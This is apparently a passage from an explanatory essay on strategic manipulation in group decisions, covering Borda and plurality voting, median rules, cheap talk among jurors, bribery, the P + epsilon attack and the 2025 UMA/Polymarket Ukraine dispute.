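Changing the rule can't remove such opportunities altogether. Suppose voters submit strict rankings of the options, any ranking is possible, and a rule picks one winner without using chance. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can get a result it prefers by submitting a false ranking, whatever the others submit. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, as stated in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011), a rule under which at least three options can win is not strategy-proof unless the result depends on only one voter. The theorem doesn't apply to majority rule between two options because only two outcomes are possible.

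Under the Borda count with three options, each agent gives two points to its first choice, one to its second and none to its third. Suppose two agents rank A, B, C and two rank B, A, C, with ties going to A. If all four are honest, A and B get six points each and A wins. If one agent that prefers B instead reports the ranking B, C, A, then A drops to five points and B wins with six. The agent already gives B the maximum, so it helps B by ranking A below C, which takes a point from A.

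The other agents can respond in kind. In the table, an agent "buries" its main rival by ranking it last.

| Agents that bury their rival | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 0 | A |
| One that prefers B | 5 | 6 | 1 | B |
| One on each side | 5 | 5 | 2 | A |
| Both that prefer B, one that prefers A | 4 | 5 | 3 | B |
| All four | 4 | 4 | 4 | A |

The last row is a Nash equilibrium, but C now has as many points as the winner even though all four agents like it least. If a fifth agent joined and ranked C first, A second and B third, C would win with six points. C would have only two if the other four agents voted honestly.

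One voter can also override a majority's first choice by ranking it last. In an example from Meir, two voters prefer b, a, c, d in that order, and a third prefers a, b, c, d. Each ballot gives three points to its first option, two to its second, one to its third and none to its last. If all three vote sincerely, b beats a by 8 points to 7. If the third voter moves b to last place, b drops to 6 points and a wins.

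### How often manipulation pays

The theorem guarantees only that at least one voter can gain in at least one combination of rankings. It does not imply that such combinations are common, that the voter will recognise one, or that the group will be worse off.

In a small group, opportunities to gain by voting for an option other than one's favourite can be frequent. Suppose three agents choose among three options by plurality, with ties going to option A. If all combinations of rankings are equally likely, at least one agent can gain this way in exactly one case in six. These are the cases in which the three agents have different favourites, so A would win the tie, and at least one agent ranks A last. That agent can make its second choice win by voting for it.

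For larger groups, Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) prove in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that a random false ballot by a random voter succeeds with non-negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or to having only two possible winners. Mossel and Rácz extend the lower bound on manipulable cases to any number of options above two. Their explicit bound is tiny, at most about one in 10¹⁶⁵ for five voters and three options, and they do not claim that it is tight. It matters because it shrinks only as a power of the number of voters, not exponentially. Both results assume that all rankings are equally likely, so they don't predict how often a false ballot would help a voter in a real group.

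Meir estimates that the probability that a single voter can gain by voting insincerely under plurality is about one over the square root of the number of voters, or 0.1% for a million voters. But under most common rules, a coalition whose size is about the square root of the number of voters, or a thousand in a million, can decide the winner in almost every case.

Finding a manipulation can be easy. Meir describes a method that works for the Borda count if the manipulator knows the other ballots. The manipulator puts its desired winner first, then fills each remaining place with any unranked option that would not overtake the desired winner from there. If no such option exists for some place, no ballot can make the desired option win.

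### Escaping the theorem with chance or payments

A rule that uses chance can be strategy-proof. If the group draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, no agent has a reason to lie. However, the first choice of one deviator in a group of five wins 20% of the time, even if the other four agree on something else. Meir cites a theorem that every strategy-proof rule that uses chance is a lottery over rules that each either depend on one voter or have only two possible winners.

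Payments can also remove the reason to lie. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, agents state how much each option is worth to them, and the option with the highest total wins. Each agent then pays an amount equal to the loss its participation causes the others. Suppose three agents each value A at 2 and a fourth values B at 10, with all other values zero. B wins, and the fourth agent pays 6, the value that the others lose. If B were worth only 5 to that agent, overstating its value would win the vote but leave it 1 worse off. This requires that the group can charge its members and that they value money the same way whatever the outcome. An agent with large enough stakes can still outbid everyone else.

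### Poor equilibria under plurality

Honest voting may not always be optimal under plurality, but the rule has many Nash equilibria. As in votes between two options, a unanimous vote is a Nash equilibrium because no agent can change the result alone. Five agents can therefore all vote for C in equilibrium even if they all rank it last.

In *Empirical Analysis of Plurality Election Equilibria*, Thompson, Lev and colleagues simulated 1,000 votes, each with ten voters, five options and random preferences. Each vote had more than a million equilibria in which no voter randomised, out of about 9.8 million possible combinations of ballots. The researchers then gave voters a bonus for voting for their true favourite, worth one millionth of the gain from moving one place up their ranking. After this change, no vote had more than 30 equilibria, and the median was three.

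With the bonus, a voter that can't change the result strictly prefers to be truthful. In the example with five votes for C, each agent would switch to its favourite. A vote for anything else can be part of an equilibrium only if it is pivotal, so the bonus removes equilibria that persist only because no single vote matters. It does not deter an agent from deviating when its vote can change the result.

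The remaining equilibria were better on average. The option that would win under truthful voting won in 42% of them, compared with 22% without the bonus. In 93% of the simulated votes, the option with the lowest total utility could no longer win. But only 4.4% of the simulated votes had a single possible winner, so voters would usually still have to coordinate.

A preference for truthfulness can also eliminate every equilibrium. This happened in 1.1% of the simulated votes, and Thompson and colleagues found it much more often with odd numbers of voters. Meir gives an example with two voters, one ranking c, a, b, d and the other d, b, a, c, and ties resolved alphabetically:

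1. Both vote truthfully, and c wins the tie with d.
2. The second voter switches to b, which beats c in a tie.
3. The first voter switches to a, which beats b in a tie.
4. The second voter can no longer change the result, so it returns to d.
5. The first voter can now make c win, so it returns to c, and the cycle starts again.

A small incentive to abstain has very different effects. Desmedt and Elkind (2010), in *Equilibria of Plurality Voting with Abstentions*, assume that voting takes a little effort and that voters can abstain. In an equilibrium without randomisation, an option can then win outright only if every voter ranks it first, and in that case one voter votes and the rest abstain. All other equilibria without randomisation are exact ties. Five agents that disagree about two options therefore have no such equilibrium, because they cannot split evenly.

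Uncertainty about the other voters can keep a group choosing poor options. When voters in Thompson and colleagues' study knew only the probability of each preference ranking, most equilibria were contests between two options. Almost any two options could be the contenders, even if every voter preferred a third. A voter who switched to that third option would give up a vote that might decide between the other two.

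### Votes on a number

A group may also have to agree on a number, such as a budget, and experimenters have set language models similar tasks. Suppose four agents want 10, 11, 12 and 13, and a fifth wants 30. If all report honestly and the group takes the mean, the result is 15.2. If the fifth agent reports 104 instead, the mean rises to exactly 30. With no limit on reports, an agent that knows the others' reports can always get the mean it wants.

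Limiting the range of reports reduces the damage from misreporting but not the incentive to do it. If reports must be between 0 and 100 and all five agents act strategically, the four that want low numbers report 0 and the fifth reports 100. The mean is then 20, which is further from what the four want than the honest mean, and the reports no longer show which number each agent wants.

Taking the median, the middle report, removes this incentive to lie. In the example, the median is 12 whether the fifth agent reports 30, 100, or any other number above 12. A report below 12 moves the result down, away from 30.

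This argument requires single-peaked preferences. An agent's preferences are single-peaked if it has one ideal number and, of any two numbers on the same side of that ideal, prefers the closer one. It may dislike overshooting more than undershooting. For example, the agent that wants 30 might prefer 12 to 31 and would still have no reason to lie.

Single-peaked preferences also rule out the majority cycle. In the cycle above, each of the three options is some agent's last choice, but under single-peaked preferences no agent ranks the middle option last. With an odd number of agents, the median ideal beats every alternative in a pairwise majority vote. In the example, the agents that want 10, 11 and 12 prefer 12 to any higher number, and those that want 12, 13 and 30 prefer it to any lower one. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Black with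 first showing, in 1948, that the median is both strategy-proof and a Condorcet winner.

*On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) shows which other rules are strategy-proof when agents report only their ideal number. If the rule must also treat agents equally and never choose a number when another would be better for some and worse for none, it must take the median of the agents' reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than agents. Adding two fixed ballots at 10 to the example lowers the result from 12 to 11. A group could use such ballots to favour a cautious default without giving anyone a reason to lie.

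Coalitions can't profit from lying either. In Meir's proof, a coalition that moves the median down must include a member whose ideal is above the old median, because members with lower ideals can't move it down by changing their reports. The move leaves that member worse off. The same reasoning applies to a move up.

### How far one deviator can move the median

Strategy-proofness limits the reasons to lie, but an agent that deviates can still affect the result. In a group of 2m + 1 agents, one agent can move the median only between the two middle reports of the other 2m. For example, if four agents in a group of five report 10, 11, 12 and 13, the fifth can put the median anywhere from 11 to 12. This limit holds even for an agent whose preferences are not single-peaked, such as one that wants the result to be as far from 12 as possible.

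The gap between those reports may be large. If the other four agents report 0, 0, 100 and 100, the fifth can set the median to any number from 0 to 100. If the group used the mean instead, with reports limited to the same range, the fifth agent could move the result only between 40 and 60. The median protects a group well when honest reports cluster together, but it gives one agent a lot of control over the result when the group is evenly divided.

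Several deviators can move the median further than one can, but as long as they are fewer than half the group, the median stays within the range of the honest reports. For example, if the honest reports are 10, 11 and 12, two deviators can put the median anywhere from 10 to 12. Three deviators in a group of five can set it to any number.

When the reports are honest estimates of a fact, the median can be less accurate than the mean. If five agents make independent, normally distributed errors of the same typical size, the median's typical error is about 20% larger than the mean's. Averaging the middle three reports uses more of the evidence, but agents can again gain by lying. If their ideal values are 10, 11, 12, 13 and 30, honest reports give an average of 12, and the agent that wants 13 can get exactly 13 by reporting 16.

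Groups that must choose several numbers can take the median of each separately. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends its analysis of strategy-proof rules to this setting when preferences are separable, meaning that what an agent wants for one number does not depend on the others. But separate medians can give a result that every agent likes less than another possible result. Suppose each of three agents wants to spend 1 on a different project and nothing on the other two. The median for each project is 0, but spending a third on each would bring all three agents closer to their ideal.

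## Discussion before the vote and the incentive to lie

In the votes described so far, agents could share what they knew only through their ballots, but most committees talk before they vote. Game theorists usually model this discussion as cheap talk, meaning that messages don't directly affect payoffs or bind anyone, and the other agents can't check them.

Agents that share a goal benefit from cheap talk because they can pool their signals and then all vote for the option the pooled evidence favours. With signals of 0.9 and 0.4, five honest agents under simple majority rule reach an accuracy of at most 0.884 without talk and 0.916 with it. If signals are right 70% of the time and Accept requires a unanimous vote, talk raises the best possible accuracy from 0.700 to 0.837. In both cases, talk lets the group decide as well as a single judge who sees all five signals. McLennan's argument applies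 to reports as well as to votes, so nobody gains by lying.

Talk can still fail among honest agents, because there is always a "babbling" equilibrium in which the messages carry no information and everyone is right to ignore them. Since the messages are ignored, nobody has a reason to choose them carefully.

### Advice from a biased agent

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models one informed agent advising one decision-maker. Suppose the agent knows a number that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The decision-maker wants to choose exactly that number, while the agent wants a choice 5 higher. If the decision-maker believed every report, the agent would add 5 to the true number. If the decision-maker expected this and subtracted 5, the agent would add 10 instead, so exact reports are not credible.

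Vaguer messages can be credible. Suppose the agent reports only whether the number is above or below 40. The decision-maker then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 20 or 70. If the number is exactly 40, the agent wants 45, which is equally far from both choices. It prefers 20 for lower numbers and 70 for higher ones, so it has no reason to lie. With a bias of 5, the agent can credibly distinguish at most three ranges. With a bias of 25 or more, it can't convey anything.

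An agent whose signal is only high or low has little room to report it vaguely. So in a vote between two options, a small difference in goals may do no harm, but a slightly larger one makes an agent's reports worthless.

### Five signals and a cautious agent

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (Coughlan, 2000) adds a straw poll to the standard jury model. The jurors cast non-binding votes, see the totals and then vote on the verdict. If they know they would all agree after pooling their evidence, truthful voting in the poll is an equilibrium under every voting rule. If they know each other's preferences and would disagree about some combinations of evidence, all voting truthfully in the poll is not an equilibrium under any voting rule.

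The jurors don't need identical utility functions to agree in this sense. Consider four honest agents and one cautious agent that wants Accept only if the probability of high risk is above 0.8. Both states are equally likely, and signals are right with probability 0.7.

| High signals out of five | Probability of high risk | Honest agents want | Cautious agent wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.986 | Accept | Accept |
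| 4 | 0.927 | Accept | Accept |
| 3 | 0.700 | Accept | Reject |
| 2 | 0.300 | Reject | Reject |
| 1 | 0.073 | Reject | Reject |
| 0 | 0.014 | Reject | Reject |

They disagree only about a 3–2 split in favour of Accept. An agent with a threshold between 0.3 and 0.7 would agree with the others in every row and could report its signal truthfully.

Suppose everyone is expected to be truthful in the poll, and the four honest agents then vote for the option with more reports. Their four votes decide the result, so the cautious agent can influence it only through its report. That report matters only if the other four signals split 2–2. In that case, if the cautious agent has a high signal, a truthful report leads to Accept, although the probability of high risk is only 0.7. It therefore reports a low signal, and the group chooses Reject. It has no reason to lie after a low signal, so it always reports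 a low signal.

The cautious agent's reports are then useless to the others. Accuracy is 0.784 whether they believe the reports or ignore them and toss a coin when their own signals tie. The cautious agent may also be worse off. If it assigns a loss of 0.8 to a wrong Accept and 0.2 to a wrong Reject, its expected loss is 0.108 when the others ignore it and break ties with a coin toss, but would be 0.082 if it could commit to telling the truth.

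If the group adopted the cautious agent's standard and chose Accept only with at least four high reports, the incentive to lie would shift to the other four agents. A low-signal agent among those four would affect the outcome only when the others had three high signals and one low one. It would want Accept in that case, so it would report a high signal.

Partisans and opposed agents cannot report credibly. A partisan for Accept always reports a high signal. An opposed agent reports the opposite of what it saw, and reversing its reports works no better than reversing its votes.

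Differences in thresholds matter less in large groups, because the pooled evidence is rarely balanced enough for the agents to disagree. The honest agents and the cautious agent disagree on about 22% of the possible draws of signals in a group of five, but on only about one draw in 77,000 in a group of 101.

### Messages that count for more than a vote

In the straw poll, a lie does as much harm as a dishonest vote because each report counts as one signal. In open discussion, a lie can carry more weight than that. Suppose a deviator knows the true state and claims to have evidence, accurate 95% of the time, that favors the wrong option. If the four honest agents believe this, they choose the wrong option unless all four of their own signals point to the right one. Group accuracy is then 0.24, compared with 0.65 if the deviator can only cast one vote or report one ordinary signal.

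The group can prevent this by giving every report the same weight, though this wastes evidence that really is better. It can also ask for proof. If each agent is known to have a signal and can show it to the others, the cautious agent will show a low signal and hide a high one. The others can then infer a high signal from its silence, and accuracy returns to 0.837. They can infer a partisan's signal in the same way. An opposed agent would hide both kinds of signal, so the others learn nothing from its silence, but it can no longer mislead them with a false report.

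### Uncertainty about the others' thresholds

Coughlan's negative result assumes that agents know each other's preferences. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2006), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules*, argue that agents who may disagree will share all their information only if they are uncertain about each other's preferences.

In their example, three jurors decide whether to convict a defendant who is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Each has a signal that is right with probability p. A lenient juror wants to acquit unless all three signals indicate guilt, while a harsh juror wants to convict if at least one does. Each juror is lenient with probability q and knows only its own type.

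Suppose a harsh juror has a signal of innocence, and the other two report truthfully. Under majority rule, its report can change the verdict in two situations:

- Both of the others are lenient and have signals of guilt. A false report of guilt produces a conviction, which the harsh juror wants.
- Both of the others are harsh and have signals of innocence. A false report of guilt again produces a conviction, but no juror would want it if they knew all three signals.

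Every unwanted verdict costs a juror the same in this example, so the harsh juror does best by telling the truth if the second situation is at least as likely as the first:

(1 − q)² × (p³ + (1 − p)³) ≥ q² × p(1 − p)

If signals are right 70% of the time, this holds for q up to 0.57. By symmetry, a lenient juror with a signal of guilt is truthful if q is at least 0.43. Both types therefore tell the truth only if q is between 0.43 and 0.57. If signals are right 90% of the time, the range widens to 0.26 to 0.74.

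Uncertainty about others' preferences therefore encourages honesty only if each type has a good chance of being in the majority. If nine jurors in ten are lenient, a harsh one tells the truth only if signals are right at least 98.8% of the time. A rare deviator in a mostly honest group knows that most others probably don't share its goal, so this uncertainty gives it little reason to be truthful.

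Austen-Smith and Feddersen also conclude that requiring members to declare their biases before a discussion can make them less willing to share their evidence.

Under unanimity, uncertainty doesn't help. When conviction requires all three votes, a harsh juror that falsely reports guilt can still vote to acquit if the other reports persuade it that the defendant is innocent. This veto protects it from the second situation, so it risks nothing by exaggerating the evidence for conviction. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove that truthful reporting by everyone is an equilibrium under unanimity only if all agents know that they would always agree after pooling their evidence. When that condition holds, truthful reporting is also an equilibrium under every other quota.

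The proof assumes one round of simultaneous messages. It also assumes that some possible evidence would persuade everyone to abandon the status quo, and that all agents agree on which signals favour which option. These last two assumptions exclude partisans and opposed agents, who would give the group more reasons to doubt its members' reports. Excluding them therefore makes the negative result stronger.

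### Why talk makes most voting rules equivalent

If agents can settle a decision in discussion, the number of votes required may hardly matter. *Deliberative Voting* (Gerardi and Yariv, 2007) proves that once agents can talk, all non-unanimous quotas have the same set of possible equilibrium outcomes. With five agents, for example, a rule that requires two votes for Accept allows the same outcomes as one that requires three or four.

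The proof starts with an outcome that the group can reach in equilibrium under one of these rules. The agents report what they know to a trusted mediator, who works out the decision and recommends the same vote to everyone. If everyone else follows the recommendation, one agent's vote can't change the result, so no agent gains by voting differently. Each agent then only has to choose whether to report truthfully, and its incentive to do so depends on how reports affect the decision, not on the quota. The agents can replace the mediator with one round of public announcements. If the decision involves chance, two of them also announce random numbers, which together serve as a coin toss.

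Gerardi and Yariv illustrate this with four jurors whose signals are right 75% of the time. Jurors 1 and 2 want to convict if the probability of guilt exceeds 0.4, and jurors 3 and 4 if it exceeds 0.6. Suppose the jury convicts whenever at least two of the first three jurors have signals of guilt. This can happen in equilibrium without discussion if two votes are enough to convict, with the first three jurors voting according to their signals and juror 4 always voting to acquit.

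If conviction requires three votes, juror 4 would have to vote to convict every time. After a signal of innocence, however, it is pivotal only when the probability of guilt is 0.5, which is below its threshold, so it prefers to acquit. With talk, the first three jurors can report their signals and all four can vote for the resulting verdict. Juror 4 is willing to do so because, whatever its own signal, the probability of guilt is at least 0.64 when the others favour conviction and at most 0.36 when they favour acquittal.

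Unanimity allows fewer outcomes. Each agent can block the change that requires everyone's vote, so it must want that change after hearing the recommendation.

Agents can still have a reason to lie during discussion despite this equivalence. The cautious agent has the same incentive to misreport a high signal whether Accept needs two, three or four votes, as long as the four honest agents follow the majority of the reports. The set of possible outcomes also includes bad ones, and a group may still reach different outcomes in that set under different rules.

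Partisans can break the equivalence. Gerardi and Yariv consider twelve jurors with no private information, nine of whom prefer acquittal and three conviction. If no juror votes for an option they can never prefer, the jury convicts if conviction requires three or fewer votes and acquits if it requires four or more. To exclude such cases, they assume that the others' information could change each juror's mind and that each juror's own information sometimes matters. They also consider only deviations by one juror at a time. In a group of five that requires four votes for Accept, two deviators can together block Accept whatever the discussion concluded.

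### How much people lie in experiments

Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, ran a laboratory experiment to test the effect of discussion. They varied whether group members had common or conflicting interests, whether members could talk before voting, and whether a decision required a simple majority, two-thirds of the votes or unanimity.

Without discussion, the three rules produced significantly different results, in the directions theory predicts. Discussion made these differences much smaller and improved decisions in every treatment. Subjects consistently revealed their private information in their messages, so they lied less than the theory of conflicting interests would suggest.

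*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) reports an earlier experiment that found a gap in the opposite direction. It tested groups of three or six under majority and unanimity rules, with and without a straw poll. Gerardi and Yariv note that subjects tended to reveal their signals in the poll, but less fully than Coughlan's model predicts. Under unanimity, many subjects voted for the option equivalent to conviction even when their own signal indicated innocence. This roughly matches the predictions for strategic voters, so an inability to reason strategically is unlikely to explain all of the honesty in the later experiment.

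In the example with the cautious agent, a mild dislike of lying might be enough to prevent misreporting, because the expected gain from misreporting a high signal is only 0.026, on a scale where the two possible errors carry losses of 0.8 and 0.2. Austen-Smith and Feddersen point out that communication that is credible when lying carries a penalty may stop being credible when that penalty is slightly smaller. Honest discussion among people therefore doesn't show that agents with no dislike of lying would be honest.

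### Two-round voting

Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Two-Round Voting*, make the straw poll a formal part of the vote. All agents vote once, see the totals and then vote again, and only the second round counts. In the equilibrium they propose, agents whose preferred option depends on the state follow their signals in the first round, then vote in the second for whichever option looks better given the totals. Partisans can vote for their favourites.

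In one of the paper's examples, 25% of agents are partisans for Accept, 30% are partisans for Reject and 45% want the option that matches the state. With the earlier lopsided signals of 0.8 and 0.6, the first round in a group of 1,000 yields about 610 Accept votes if the risk is high and 520 if it is low. Both totals are majorities, so a single round would choose Accept in either state. With two rounds, the 450 non-partisans can infer the state from the first total, since more than about 567 Accept votes indicates high risk. They then all vote for the option that matches the state, and Accept gets about 700 votes if the risk is high and 250 if it is low.

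A single round can also reach the right decision in large groups, but the known equilibria require agents to randomise at carefully calculated rates or take on different roles, and two-round voting requires neither. The paper proves that every approximate strong equilibrium of the two-round vote leads to the informed majority decision with high probability. In simulations with AI voters and lopsided signals, groups that used a reasoning model reached that decision more often with two rounds than with one.

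The guarantee requires stability against coalitions. Without it, agents can ignore the first round and play any equilibrium of the one-round vote in the second, including a poor one in which no single vote matters. The results are also about large groups. In a group of five, the first round is a straw poll, and the cautious agent has the same reason to lie in it.

The model includes partisans on both sides, but it has no opposed agents. A large enough block of them could make the first round useless. Suppose that 800 honest agents follow their signals, which favor Accept with probability 0.8 when the risk is high and 0.6 when it is low, while 200 opposed agents agree on a vote in advance. Accept then gets about 640 votes if the risk is high and the block votes Reject, but about 680 if the risk is low and the block votes Accept. More Accept votes may therefore mean lower risk, and honest agents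 that don't know the block's plan can't interpret the result.

### A decision rule for a biased committee

Sometimes all the agents share a bias that the person who sets the rules, called the principal, does not have. For example, a board may be more eager for a merger than the shareholders are. In *Optimal Decision Mechanisms for Committees*, Kattwinkel and Winter (2026) ask which rule is best for the principal when the agents require less evidence for Accept than the principal does. They allow any procedure, including ones that question the agents in turn, and prove that a single vote with two cutoffs is at least as good. The principal should choose Accept only if the number of Accept votes falls between the cutoffs.

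The paper's example has nine agents whose signals are right two-thirds of the time. The agents want Accept when at least three signals are high, and the principal wants it only when at least five are. The table adds specific payoffs to this example. Both states are equally likely, the principal considers the two errors equally bad, and the agents consider a wrong Reject sixteen times as bad as a wrong Accept.

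| Accept votes needed for Accept | Is truthful voting an equilibrium? | Accuracy if agents vote truthfully |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 | No | 0.855 |
| 3 to 9 | Yes | 0.684 |
| 4 to 8 | Yes | 0.791 |

Under the first rule, an agent with a low signal is pivotal when four others vote Accept. There are then four high signals, which is enough for the agent to prefer Accept, so it votes Accept despite its own signal.

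Under the third rule, a false Accept vote can hurt the agent. If three others vote Accept, the false vote raises the total to four and produces the result the agent wants. But if all eight others vote Accept, it raises the total to nine, and the group chooses Reject even though high risk is more than 99% likely. The second case has a probability of about 1.3%, compared with 20% for the first, but the agent has about eighteen times as much at stake in it, so on balance the agent does better by voting truthfully. With these payoffs, the principal can raise accuracy slightly further, to 0.793, by choosing Reject about 4% of the time when there are exactly four Accept votes.

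Kattwinkel and Winter note that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule, under which a defendant in a capital case was acquitted if the judges unanimously found him guilty. They prove that if the principal's threshold is high enough, any optimal rule that depends on the votes must sometimes reject an option because it has too much support.

The model assumes that the principal can commit to the rule and knows the agents' threshold, and that all the agents share that threshold, so it fits a committee with a common bias better than an honest group with one deviator. The rule also depends on the agents not coordinating their votes. If they can pool their signals first, they can cast between four and eight Accept votes whenever at least three signals are high, and accuracy falls back to 0.684. Kattwinkel and Winter cite a finding by Ali and Bohren that a principal can gain from banning discussion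 when more votes for an option can make it lose.

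## Bribes and outside stakes

An agent that starts with the group's utility function can acquire a different one if it takes a bribe, bets on the outcome, or owns something whose price depends on the decision. A bribe changes the payoffs of a game, so it can change which strategy profiles are Nash equilibria (Ethereum Foundation, 2016).

### Paying for a vote or for a result

If a right decision is worth 1 to an honest agent, voting against its signal lowers its expected utility by 0.106 in the five-agent baseline and by about 0.000005 in a group of 101. If the agent values money on the same scale, a briber who can check its vote has to pay only slightly more than this loss.

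A bet pays according to the result, however the agent voted. If the agent wins an amount s when the group chooses Accept, its expected gain from voting Accept after a low signal is

0.265 × (s − 0.4)

The agent deviates if its bet s is greater than 0.4. This threshold is the same in a baseline group of any odd size, because the chance of being pivotal multiplies both the winnings and the harm to the group. With a bet between 0.4 and 1, the agent always votes Accept but would still prefer Reject if it knew the risk was low, while with a bet above 1 it is a partisan. An asset that gains value when Accept wins has the same effect as a bet.

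Large groups are therefore especially easy to bribe. If each agent believes that it alone has received an offer, a briber can buy three votes in a group of five for about 0.32, and 51 votes in a group of 101 for about 0.0003. If the agents instead know that the briber already has a safe majority, one more vote changes nothing and any payment is enough. In *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, Newman (2023) makes a similar argument about miners, the computer operators who maintain some blockchains (shared public ledgers). A briber can arrange an attack so that each miner's choice barely affects whether it succeeds, and a small miner bears little of the damage.

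### Rewards for voting with the majority

Some online systems need answers that their software cannot check, such as who won an election. They can let many people vote and pay those who vote with the majority. *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) analyses one such system, SchellingCoin. With a reward of 10, a voter's payoffs are as follows.

| | Most others vote for the truth | Most others vote for the falsehood |
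|---|---|---|
| Vote for the truth | 10 | 0 |
| Vote for the falsehood | 0 | 10 |

A voter who expects the others to be truthful should be truthful too. But if everyone expects the false answer to win, voting for it is just as stable. There is also an equilibrium in which everyone tosses a coin. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain prediction markets, explains that such systems often work because the truth is an obvious answer that voters can coordinate on.

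Truthful voting may not be an equilibrium if the evidence is misleading. It is one in the baseline, where an agent in a group of five expects a reward of 7.5 if it follows its signal and 5.2 if it votes against it. In the earlier lopsided example, however, 80% of agents see a high signal when the risk is high and 60% do when it is low. An agent with a low signal in a large group knows that most others have high signals in either state, so even without a bribe, it votes Accept to collect the reward instead of warning the group.

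### The P + epsilon attack

Buterin credits Andrew Miller with an attack on these systems that may cost the attacker nothing. Suppose the normal reward, P, is 10 and a small bonus, epsilon, is 1. The briber promises P + epsilon, or 11, to everyone who votes for the falsehood, but pays only if the truth wins.

| | Truth wins either way | Falsehood wins either way | This vote decides |
|---|---|---|---|
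| Vote for the truth | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Vote for the falsehood | 11 | 10 | 10 |

If the truth is going to win, a false vote earns 11 from the briber, while a true vote earns 10 from the system. If the falsehood is going to win, a false vote earns 10 from the system, while a true vote earns nothing. A voter who cares only about money therefore has no reason to be truthful, whatever it expects the others to do. If everyone accepts the offer, the falsehood wins, the system pays the rewards, and the briber owes nothing.

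Buterin's own table omits the case in which one vote decides the result. In that case the voter gets 10 either way, so the false vote is only weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than the true vote and sometimes better. A commenter on DanielVarga's *The P + epsilon Attack (Precommitment in cryptoeconomics)* (2015) questioned whether a game with a dominant strategy could still have more than one equilibrium. This game has a second equilibrium, in which 51 of 101 voters are truthful and 50 are not. Each truthful voter casts a deciding vote and would gain nothing by switching. The truth wins, and the other 50 voters each receive 11 from the briber, who pays 550 in total.

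To reach this equilibrium, voters must agree on who votes which way. Buterin discusses a version without assigned roles, in which everyone votes for the truth with probability 0.6 and for the falsehood with probability 0.4. In a large group, the truth would nearly always win, and voters would collect some of the briber's money. But each voter could earn about 0.6 more on average by always voting for the falsehood. If all voters must use the same strategy, the only equilibrium is for everyone to vote for the falsehood.

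### Conditions for a free attack

Voters must believe the promise. A voter who is sure that the true answer will win accepts an offer of 11 only if the chance of payment is above 91%. Offering 20 lowers that threshold to 50% and adds nothing to the briber's bill if the attack succeeds. The briber can also put the money into a blockchain program that pays automatically. With 101 voters and an offer of 11, the program needs to hold only 550, because the true answer can win with at most 50 votes against it.

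Some voters may also dislike lying. If a false vote feels as bad as losing 2, a voter who expects the truth to win refuses a bribe of 11 but accepts anything over 12. If the same voter expects the falsehood to win, it votes for it without a bribe, since 10 minus 2 leaves 8 and a truthful vote would earn nothing. Buterin suggests that altruism may be why Bitcoin-style mining has survived, even though it is open to the same attack in theory.

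The calculation also assumes that the first vote is final and that voters can show the briber how they voted. Appeals and secret ballots are meant to remove these two conditions.

### The Ukraine minerals question

The disputes at Polymarket, a website where people bet on events, involve large voters and voters with bets of their own, rather than a public promise like Miller's. Polymarket relies on UMA, a service that settles questions of fact for programs on blockchains. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes the process. Somebody proposes an answer and puts up a deposit. If nobody objects within a set period, the answer stands. Otherwise, holders of UMA's tokens vote over two to four days, first submitting hidden votes and then revealing them. Voters who get the answer "wrong", which in practice means those in the minority,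 lose some of their tokens. UMA is therefore a majority-reward system with votes weighted by wealth.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* (Malwa, 2025) reports that the market's probability of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March. UMA's voters settled the question as "yes", although the two countries had not announced an agreement.

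Blockchain records show that an account called BornTooLate.eth voted "yes" and held about 1.3 million tokens, which made it one of the five largest voters. *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025) calls this an attack and estimates that the tokens would have cost over $2 million. But the owner had started buying them more than a year earlier, and the biggest winner in the market made only about $55,000. The report does not connect the owner to any bet.

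*Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025), a much weaker source, claims that one holder controlled three accounts with 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes. If it is right, about 20 million tokens voted, and BornTooLate.eth's known holding was some 6.5% of them. *SoK* puts the share needed to pass a result at about 65%, so voters with another 40% of the tokens must also have chosen "yes". They may have believed "yes" was correct, or expected it to win and wanted to avoid the penalty. *SoK* mentions this dispute as an example of the fear that large holders can create by showing their position early.

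Another allegation, from an X user quoted in the same weak source, is that Polymarket clarified its rules only after everyone had submitted their votes. If so, voters could no longer act on the clarification, and its timing could explain the false result without a bribe.

Polymarket said the market had settled against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but refused refunds because it said this was not a "market failure". It promised clearer rules and said it would work with UMA to prevent a repeat. Malwa reports that Polymarket conceded the market had closed too soon but stood by UMA's voting process. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack and said the system had worked as intended. After a later dispute, UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion and that token holders want an honest system because manipulation would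 make their tokens worthless.

### Changes since March 2025

On 8 May 2025, UMA began showing Polymarket's clarifications inside its voting app so that all voters would see them before voting. This change addresses the alleged timing problem but does not prove that the problem caused the Ukraine result.

A larger change restricted who may propose answers. In *UMIP-189*, Poettcker (2025) proposed a new contract that lets Polymarket limit proposals in a market to an approved list. UMA's voters approved it on 6 August, The Block reported in *UMA's oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. To join the list, a proposer must have made at least five proposals in the past six months, and UMA must have found more than 95% of them accurate. Anyone can still object to a proposal, and token holders still decide any dispute.

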